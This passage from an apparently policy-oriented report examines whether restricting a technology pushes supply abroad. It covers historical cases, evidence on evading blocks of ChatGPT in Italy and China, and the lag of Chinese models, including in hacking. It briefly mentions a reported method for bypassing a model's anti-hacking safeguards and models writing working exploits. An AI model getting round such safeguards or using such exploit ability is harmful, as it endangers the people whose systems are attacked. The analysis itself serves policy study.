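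Gilbert's team worked in the British laboratory for a month and failed. A speck of dried rat DNA, left on a glass tube or plate, had apparently mixed with the human material they prepared for the trip. Gilbert's account, in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, describes a laboratory that staff could sterilise completely if an alarm went off, so "less stringent" British rules did not mean careless conditions. A regulator worried about escaping bacteria might have been content to see the experiment go there.

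The American company Genentech succeeded first. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that in August 1978 Genentech researchers in California inserted chemically synthesised genes into bacteria, which then produced human insulin. Genentech used a different method from Gilbert's and was outside the NIH's authority, so it did not need to go abroad, as Gilbert had for his one expensive attempt. A government that regulates only some of its own developers may find that the unregulated ones replace the restricted work before any foreign developer does.

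### Stem cells after 2001

The United States restricted another area of biology in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and the research was controversial because scientists obtain them from embryos. Federal money could support research only on stocks of these cells, called lines, that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money if they kept that work in separate laboratories.

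Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how new restrictions affected American stem-cell research. They counted how many later papers cited 16 foundational papers each year, separating American authors from foreign ones. Because the American share of science was shrinking in general, they made the same count for early papers on RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes that also emerged in the United States in 1998 but faced no new restriction. If American stem-cell research fell further behind than American work on RNA interference, they attributed the difference to the policy.

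By this measure, American output was about 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Scientists who worked with foreign co-authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards. Interviews suggested that money was the reason the leading universities did better. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about 50 million dollars in donor support by 2006.

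The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* goes further, claiming that the limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to contribute. The timing supports this explanation more for donors than for states. Several states promised money, but Furman and colleagues found that little of it had reached laboratories when the recovery began.

Harvard's new laboratories were legal because the policy limited funding and did not ban the research. Under a ban, they would have had to close, and their scientists would have had to stop the work, break the law or move abroad. The study shows how quickly well-connected researchers can replace one source of money with another, but not how many would emigrate if the work became a crime. It also does not provide a leakage rate, because it compares American research with foreign research, and the gap can widen whether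 Americans do less or foreigners do more. The cause of the first drop is uncertain too. The drop began in 2001, and Furman and colleagues accept that doubt about the coming policy may have put scientists off before the policy itself did.

### American encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the United States restricted its export but not its use at home, so an American software company could sell the strongest encryption to an American bank but not freely to a German one. The rule was meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but foreign suppliers could defeat it by offering them an alternative to the American product.

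An encryption key is a string of bits (binary digits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that before 1996 the government treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. Late that year it moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The department allowed some exports of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for "recovery" features, which give access to the encrypted data without the user's key.

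By 1999, other countries had their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption methods, most with keys of 112 bits or more. Some of these methods, such as the Swiss cipher IDEA, were also foreign.

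The survey is limited evidence of leakage. Hoffman and colleagues counted products, not sales, and found most of the new ones by searching the web, so part of the growth may reflect better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied for looser controls, paid for some of the work. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which found that American software still dominated world markets and suggested that the controls had discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. If so, the restriction worked for a time mainly because foreigners kept buying leading American programs with weak protection.

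The company Brokat is better evidence that customers switched. It sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. According to a 1998 report by government advisers, within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, 250 employees and a branch in the United States. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the control on that one feature had given a foreign company a way into a much larger business.

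All the main producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent, but the American rules were stricter. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by civil-liberties groups, found that few countries had strong controls on domestic use. Foreign sellers advertised that buying American products meant paperwork and possibly weak encryption.

The United States announced a simpler encryption export policy in September 1999 and issued the regulations on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), exporters still had to submit products for review before sale and report on exports afterwards, and officials could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. Foreign competition was one of several pressures for the change, along with the growth of online commerce and court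 challenges by people who argued that code is speech. Hoffman and colleagues left it to later research to separate the effect of the controls from that of the internet's growth, which would have created foreign encryption companies in any case.

### Pirate radio off Britain

In the mid-1960s more than a dozen ships broadcast pop music to Britain from just outside its three-mile territorial limit. The BBC played little pop, and the stations drew very large audiences. Parliament banned broadcasts from British waters and British-registered ships in the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, but that ban did not apply to foreign-registered ships further out.

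Parliament therefore also targeted the people on land who kept the ships going. The 1967 Act made it an offence to supply or install radio equipment for a ship if the supplier knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the ship would use it to broadcast. *Shutting down pop stations*, a critical account from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that it also became illegal to bring supplies or buy advertising. The advertising ban was easy to enforce. Pirate stations earned their money from advertisements aimed at British listeners, and an advertisement has to name the product, so anyone with a radio could identify an offender.

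The pirate stations went off the air one by one on 14 August 1967, before the Act took effect at midnight. Only Radio Caroline continued, with supplies from the Continent. The BBC launched a pop station, Radio 1, on 30 September, partly in response to the pirates, and hired some of their disc jockeys. Radio 1 may explain why so few pirates returned, since listeners could now hear similar music legally, but it launched too late to explain the closures.

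Caroline moved its base to the Netherlands, which did not pass a comparable law until 1974, according to Ship Technology's *Pirate radio*. Countries closed off such bases one at a time, with Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands legislating in turn (Harris, *Broadcasting From The High Seas*, 1977). Ireland's *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968* applied to Irish citizens on the high seas as well as to people in Ireland (Irish Statute Book). Britain later extended its Act to broadcasts from designated areas of the high seas, but Caroline kept returning to the air in various forms.

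### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, required its members to cut and later end production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean electronics. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so the treaty would have achieved little if factories had moved to countries that stayed out.

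The Montreal Protocol's negotiators restricted trade with non-members. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members, under the article reproduced in UNEP's *Control of trade with non-Parties*. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the measures that followed. Members had to ban exports to non-members from 1993, and they also had to stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A country that stayed outside the treaty would lose its foreign supply of CFCs and many of its customers. A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it already met the treaty's limits, as Brack notes in his account of the trade rules.

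The treaty also provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards. Experts advised against this in 1993 because traces were often impossible to detect and otherwise expensive to find, and the range of goods was enormous. Members dropped the idea, but by then the threat may already have helped persuade South Korea to join, which it did in 1992. South Korea's CFC producers were growing quickly and supplied 52 per cent of its consumption in 1990, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had also exported electronics worth 13.5 billion dollars in 1989 and stood to lose access to its main markets in the United States and Europe if it stayed out.

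Trade threats alone did not persuade India and China, the largest developing countries, which made it clear that they would join only with adequate financial help. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Developing countries also got ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. Each new member then left the remaining non-members with fewer places to sell, and by 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the trade rules and the money. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to bring countries in or to stop factories from moving out.

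Few factories moved to escape the controls. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main chemicals fell by 88 per cent in the European Union and 85 per cent in Japan, and American consumption fell to zero in official figures. It nearly doubled in China, which was still in its grace period. Cheap substitutes helped a great deal, though industry had warned that none existed. Many companies replaced CFCs faster and at lower cost than they had predicted, and some electronics manufacturers saved money by redesigning production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

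Smuggling persisted because owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed CFCs to service them, and black-market CFCs were cheaper than the alternatives. Smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade, or sell shipments in countries they were supposedly only passing through. The OECD cites a 1997 estimate that 20,000 tonnes were smuggled each year, roughly 5 or 6 per cent of what the United States alone had consumed in 1986. In response, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1997 that every country must license imports and exports, so that officials could compare one country's records with another's.

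### Comparing the cases

The table compares these restrictions with French controls on printing. "Home market" means the market of the country or countries that imposed the restriction. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Ease of copying | Visibility of production | Suppliers' dependence on the home market | Legal substitute | Agreement among supplier states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
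| Printing in France | Medium: needs a press | Medium: shops and crates | Partial | Often none for banned works | Weak and uneven | Wide evasion, then a sharp fall in Swiss imports after 1783 |
| Modified soy in Brazil | High: the crop is the seed | Low: needs a laboratory test | Low | Conventional soy | None | Ban collapsed in one state, then legalisation |
| Insulin research | Low: needs rare skills | High: few suitable laboratories | Low | Synthetic genes | Partial: British rules were looser | One failed attempt abroad, success at home |
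| Stem-cell research | Low: needs rare skills | High: scientists publish | Low | Older cell lines, private money | Weak | Sharp fall, then recovery by 2007 |
| Encryption exports | High: software | Low: needs only programmers | Low | Weaker export versions | Partial | Foreign products spread, then relaxation |
| Offshore radio | Low: needs a ship and transmitter | High: anyone can tune in | High | BBC Radio 1 | Grew country by country | Nearly all stations closed at once |
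| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Low: needs a chemical plant | High for plants, low for smuggled cylinders | High for exporters of goods | Cheap alternatives | Nearly universal by 1997 | Large cuts, some smuggling |

The restrictions on radio and ozone-depleting chemicals worked best. In both cases production was hard to hide, suppliers needed customers who were subject to the rules, and legal substitutes became available. Soy and encryption were easy to copy, and foreign producers could stay in business without the home market. In these respects, published model weights are closer to soy and encryption, while the data centres that train frontier models are closer to chemical plants.

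This comparison can't show which of the five features mattered most. Even if each were only a yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, and the table has seven rows. Favourable features also tended to occur together. The ozone case had substitutes, trade penalties, financial help and broad agreement at once, so nobody can say whether the treaty would have worked without one of them.

The cases are also hand-picked. They are well documented because something notable happened, whereas a restriction that worked without incident, or that nobody tried to evade, would leave fewer records. A different selection could make foreign supply look stronger or weaker. These cases show that restrictions don't always just move supply abroad and that even a determined government can't always prevent that move, but they can't establish how likely either outcome is for a new technology.

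## Do people already obtain blocked AI services from abroad?

Governments and suppliers have cut people off from hosted AI models several times since 2022, and researchers have measured some of the effects. They can't directly count the people who get round a block, because those people have good reason not to say so. Researchers instead make estimates from indirect signs, such as web searches for circumvention tools or a sudden rise in the use of certain words in scientific papers.

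### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which began the next day. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded to the complaints, and Italians regained access on 28 April. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

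Italy's block was sudden and its neighbours had none, so economists could compare the countries. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of every change to a public project. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used these records to measure how Italian programmers' output changed after the block. They then subtracted the change among Austrian and French programmers over the same days to remove the effects of anything common to all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

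The paper reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days of the block. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day, and the block apparently cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did releases by users without an affiliation.

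The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no overall effect on how much code Italians produced. Less experienced users became slightly more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing them down. But Italian users as a whole closed about a third fewer "issues", the reported faults and requests that programmers work through.

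*Beyond Code* (2025) puts the loss at 8.7 per cent of Italian developers' productivity in the first week. The two results conflict, perhaps because they rest on different measures of output. Neither gives a leakage rate, even if it is exactly right. Suppose that losing ChatGPT lowers a programmer's output by E per cent, and that a share c of users keep their access by getting round the block. The measured loss is then

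M = (1 − c) × E

If nobody got round the Italian block, a measured loss of 8.7 per cent is the true effect of losing ChatGPT, but if half the users did, the true effect is 17.4 per cent. We can get only the measured loss from the data, not the share of users who got round the block or the true effect. A measured loss of zero would be just as ambiguous, since programmers might have kept their access, switched to Copilot or never gained anything from ChatGPT.

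Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, often in another country, so that the user appears to be there. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. They also checked Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians who entered it through unlisted access points, which are harder to block, rose by 9 to 10 per cent, while ordinary connections hardly changed.

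Kreitmeir and Raschky take the brief surge in searches as a sign that people looked for a way in and found one, but people who gave up would have stopped searching too. The rise in Tor connections is better evidence because it reflects use of a tool that can bypass the block. However, people use Tor for many purposes, and nobody knows how many of the new users wanted ChatGPT. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so people may have evaded the block mainly on private devices. Together these results show that a noticeable number of Italians tried to get round the block within one working day, but not what share of ChatGPT's Italian users succeeded.

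### Countries that never had access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Google does not offer its chatbot Gemini in those three countries either. In ChatGPT's early months, users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account.

China has two more barriers. One is a registration regime that works much like a release licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, explain that a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Companies had completed this filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025, and their products must display the filing number. The other is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites and slows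 connections to others. A Chinese resident who uses ChatGPT has therefore got around controls imposed by both the Chinese state and the American supplier.

Many Chinese scientists seem to have used ChatGPT without legal access. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated how many scientific papers contained text that ChatGPT had helped to write, in countries with and without legal access. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", so the researchers trained a program to recognise its style, using thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed and copies that ChatGPT had polished. They then ran the program on the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. The sample included about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine and 106,000 in physics, computing and related fields,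 all posted between 2019 and March 2024.

By August 2023 the program flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. The table gives the difference after adjusting for field and month. It counts a paper as coming from a country without access only if none of its authors had legal access. The first column covers the weeks before Google announced a rival, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public.

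| Preprints | 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | 30 November 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | 7.9 points higher without access |
| Physics, computing and related fields | 2.1 points lower without access | 2.2 points higher without access |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | 0.7 points lower without access | 2.2 points higher without access |

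The differences in the second column are all statistically distinguishable from zero, but none of those in the first are. The first column leaves less doubt about which chatbot the scientists used, but it is weak evidence about the restriction. Papers take months to write, so few of those posted by early February could have involved ChatGPT, and the program flagged little more than it had before ChatGPT existed. There was far more use to measure in the longer period, but scientists could also have turned to other models. A Chinese alternative probably doesn't explain the first part of the gap, which opened before Baidu released its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023.

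The method could also mislead because it detects a writing style, so it would miss a scientist who used ChatGPT only to write code or summarise papers. If scientists in Germany or the United States used it mainly for such tasks while Chinese scientists used it to improve their English, the gap would reflect language more than access. The researchers also had to guess how people instruct ChatGPT to polish a text, and their guesses might fit some countries better than others. False positives are a smaller worry. Before ChatGPT existed, the program wrongly flagged 2 to 3 per cent of papers from countries without access and 2 to 4.5 per cent of the others, so its errors would have tended to make the gap in physics and computing look smaller.

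Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective, at least in science, which is somewhat stronger than their comparison allows. A leakage rate compares actual use with the use there would have been without the restriction. If Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT in 22 per cent of their abstracts anyway, leakage was complete, but if they would have used it in 40 per cent, the restriction prevented almost half of the use. Bao and colleagues try to settle this by comparing Asian countries, reasoning that scientists in South Korea and China need similar help with English. The comparison makes it less likely that the restriction prevented much use, but the two countries also differ in how they reward scientists for publishing. The safer conclusion is that the restriction failed to keep use in China below the level in countries without one.

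Scientists are also an unusual group, because they have strong reasons to publish in English and many are good with computers. Other people in China might have given up the first time a connection was refused.

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, sellers began offering ready-made accounts to people without access, and intermediaries passed on customers' requests from a permitted country. Like the contractors who carried Neuchâtel's books into France, these sellers charge for taking on the risk of enforcement. AI companies can raise that price by tightening their blocking, as OpenAI did on 9 July 2024 after it continued to detect automated requests from China. Use from China had therefore gone on for at least a year and a half, and OpenAI could see some of it.

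It is uncertain how much of this use continues, because there seems to be no measurement for 2025 or 2026 comparable to Bao and colleagues'. Their method would be harder to repeat now that Chinese scientists can choose among hundreds of registered models whose style may resemble ChatGPT's. The recent evidence is limited to reports about a few determined users. CEPA, an American think tank, mentions that China reportedly got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter article, claims that several Chinese laboratories trained models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. If these reports are true, well-resourced organisations still get access to blocked models. The reports don't cover the general public, who probably have less reason to seek out blocked services now that lawful Chinese models have improved.

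### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States, the main supplier of frontier models, cut off foreign users itself. On 9 June Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded relative of Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls its strongest cybersecurity model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter, which National Law Review describes as an unpublished order requiring an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

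The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic disputed the danger, arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted, and the government published no evidence that would let anyone check the claim.

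The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026) described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement altogether, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Anthropic continued to limit Mythos to approved American institutions.

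For those 19 days, users could not get around the block with a VPN the way users in Italy or China could. A VPN can make a user in Milan appear to be in Zurich, but this doesn't help if the supplier also refuses users in Zurich. Users who wanted Fable had to go without or choose another model.

Rival developers quickly offered alternatives. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that customers anywhere could download and run it on their own hardware. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a programming model the same day. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the releases by Z.ai, Rio and Sakana as responses to the order. That may be true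 of the timing and advertising, but large models take a long time to train, so at least the Chinese ones would have appeared soon anyway.

Press coverage in the following weeks often suggested that users were moving to China. The headline of Shen (2026), *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, refers to an opportunity for Zhipu rather than to customers it had gained. James (2026), in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, reported at the end of June that GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings, but these compare models and don't count their users. Zhipu's shares closed 33 per cent higher on the Monday after the order, according to AI Central. Investors evidently expected Zhipu to gain customers, and they may have been right, but the rise in the share price doesn't show whether it did.

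A spokesperson for the European Commission said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and a member of the European Parliament called for Europe to build its own frontier AI. CEPA notes that shortly before the order, the Commission had presented a plan to reduce its dependence on American technology, so the order strengthened an existing policy. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that foreigners must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-source models, largely Chinese, that are somewhat less advanced. His argument is a forecast, though many may choose the second option.

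The only large usage figure in this debate comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they select. Chinese models' share of its traffic, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent in mid-2026. This is a real shift, but most of it must have happened before June 2026, and neither Graylin and Rosenwasser nor National Law Review gives a figure for the weeks on either side of the order. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, and many probably watch prices closely. The figure excludes people who use a chatbot through its own website.

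An analyst would need daily usage data from before and after 12 June to attribute a shift to the order, ideally with a comparison group, as France and Austria were for Italy. No country could be that group because Anthropic switched off the models everywhere at once. Public sources do not show any measured movement of users caused by the order.

The movement may have been small because Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models still worked. Customers could easily return to whatever they had used the week before, which for most of them was probably an American model. A cut-off that lasted a year and covered every American model would give users much more reason to leave. The episode is therefore weak evidence either for or against the claim that export controls drive customers to China.

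Users who switched to GLM-5.2 got a weaker substitute. American government evaluators judged it comparable overall to an Anthropic model released about six months earlier. A foreigner could not have obtained Mythos-level hacking ability by downloading GLM-5.2 that June, if that ability was what the government wanted to withhold.

### What inconvenience can do

Many people who could get round a block never try. In the best-known experiment on this, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave randomly selected students in Beijing free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky's summary of the results, which were published in 2019, free access alone did not lead the students to seek out uncensored information. Students who were also encouraged to use the tools did read more of it, and their knowledge and political beliefs changed.

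This result suggests that a government can keep most people from reading foreign news with an imperfect firewall, if most of them are not looking for it. But the experiment does not show that inconvenience kept the students away, since removing it changed little. Years of censorship may have left them unaware of what they were missing, or they may have had other interests. The result also may not carry over to AI, because a chatbot may let a student finish an English essay in half the time, and a banned newspaper offers no such immediate help with coursework.

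A sudden block can increase evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, which found that when China blocked Instagram, many users who had been content with the censored internet started using circumvention tools. These people already had accounts and friends on the service and knew what they had lost. Italy's ChatGPT users were in a similar position in April 2023, while Chen and Yang's students were not. This suggests that a block deters more people if it comes before a service is popular.

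A simple condition helps to reconcile these findings. A person has reason to get round a block if

v − a > c

where v is the value of the blocked service to that person, a is the value of the best lawful alternative, and c is the cost of getting round the block in money, time and risk. For Chinese scientists in early 2023, v was high because they had to publish in English, and a was low because no Chinese chatbot was open to the general public. Italian programmers could get round their block cheaply, but they also had Copilot, so some of them had little reason to bother. For most of the students in Beijing v was apparently so low that even a cost of zero made no difference.

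The condition also implies that a government can reduce evasion without changing the firewall, by allowing a good domestic product. China now has hundreds of such products. Stricter policing instead raises c, and research on digital piracy cited by Bao and colleagues suggests that this deters casual users more than professional ones.

A porous block therefore mainly affects ordinary users and companies that operate openly. A hospital or a bank can't easily build a public service on accounts bought from a reseller. In China, such a service would also lack the filing number that every registered product displays, so an inspector could easily spot it. If lawmakers want to protect the general public from a product, a block that keeps it out of shops, schools and workplaces may achieve most of what they intended, even if thousands of enthusiasts keep using it at home.

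However, the people who get past a block are not a random sample of users. Suppose a block stops 90 of every 100 users, and one of the 100 wants to use the model to break into other people's computers. That person has a strong motive and probably the skills to evade the block, so is likely to be among the ten who get through. If so, the block lets through 10 per cent of users but close to 100 per cent of the harm. It may even make this user harder to catch, because the supplier sees only a reseller's account and cannot tell which of the reseller's customers sent a request.

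Suppliers can do more against determined users than the restricting country can, because they control the servers. OpenAI's tightening in 2024 shows that suppliers can detect some of the evasion, but also that the original restriction had not kept everyone out. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all account-based access to Fable within hours, but only by blocking Americans as well.

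## Would foreign developers catch up and keep advancing if domestic development stopped?

For most countries the answer is plainly yes, because foreign developers are already ahead of domestic ones. If Britain or France halted frontier training, American companies would carry on. The outcome is uncertain only for the leading country, which in 2026 is the United States, and its most important followers are Chinese. If the United States halted, the time they would need to catch up would depend largely on how far behind they are now. They might then struggle to build something better, depending on how much of their current speed comes from following American developers.

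### The gap in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

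The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if it beat that model in at least 5 per cent of re-estimates from resampled data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Even that may be too short. Epoch itself notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

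Comparing open with closed models is also different from comparing foreign with domestic ones, because American companies publish some weights and Chinese companies keep some private. In this period the difference was small. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, which Epoch does not list as open-weight, scored 150.2 in the same month, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scored 140.8. Epoch's four-month figure is therefore a fair estimate of China's lag in early 2026, but it would stop being one if an American company published the weights of a leading model or Chinese companies began to keep their best models' weights private.

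In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI's method treats models like pupils sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

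p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It put ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean about ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

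DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The company had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests that are not public. In one of them, PortBench, models rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, both scored 96. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly run copy would make the gap look too wide.

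By July the lag looked shorter. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's June model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February in hacking, a lag of four. The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares only two models and the July benchmarks left out the abstract-reasoning puzzles on which DeepSeek had done badly.

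In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models' hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a long attack on a simulated company, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

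AISI cautions that this result does not predict future progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps.

A lag in months can hide a jump like that. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag using a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. A closed model had first reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago a closed model reached Zhipu's June level, not how long Zhipu would need to reach 60.

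Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came closer on that index. It scored 57, three points below the best closed American model, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Its hacking was much further behind. In a preliminary joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. In AISI's simulated company, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so an average can understate what a patient attacker would get out of it.

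The boldest claim about Chinese progress comes from an unnamed American AI developer, which said in September that Zhipu's newest model, evidently GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (Axios, 2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China cited the developer's claim in the foreword to their joint report on Chinese models. The committees' chairmen conclude that in critical areas one can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind".

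Their evidence covers one skill, and it comes from a company that competes with Zhipu. The chairmen say Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so the lag they describe is five months, not six. An October summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index of hacking ability. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

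| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
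| AISI, July | Two open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
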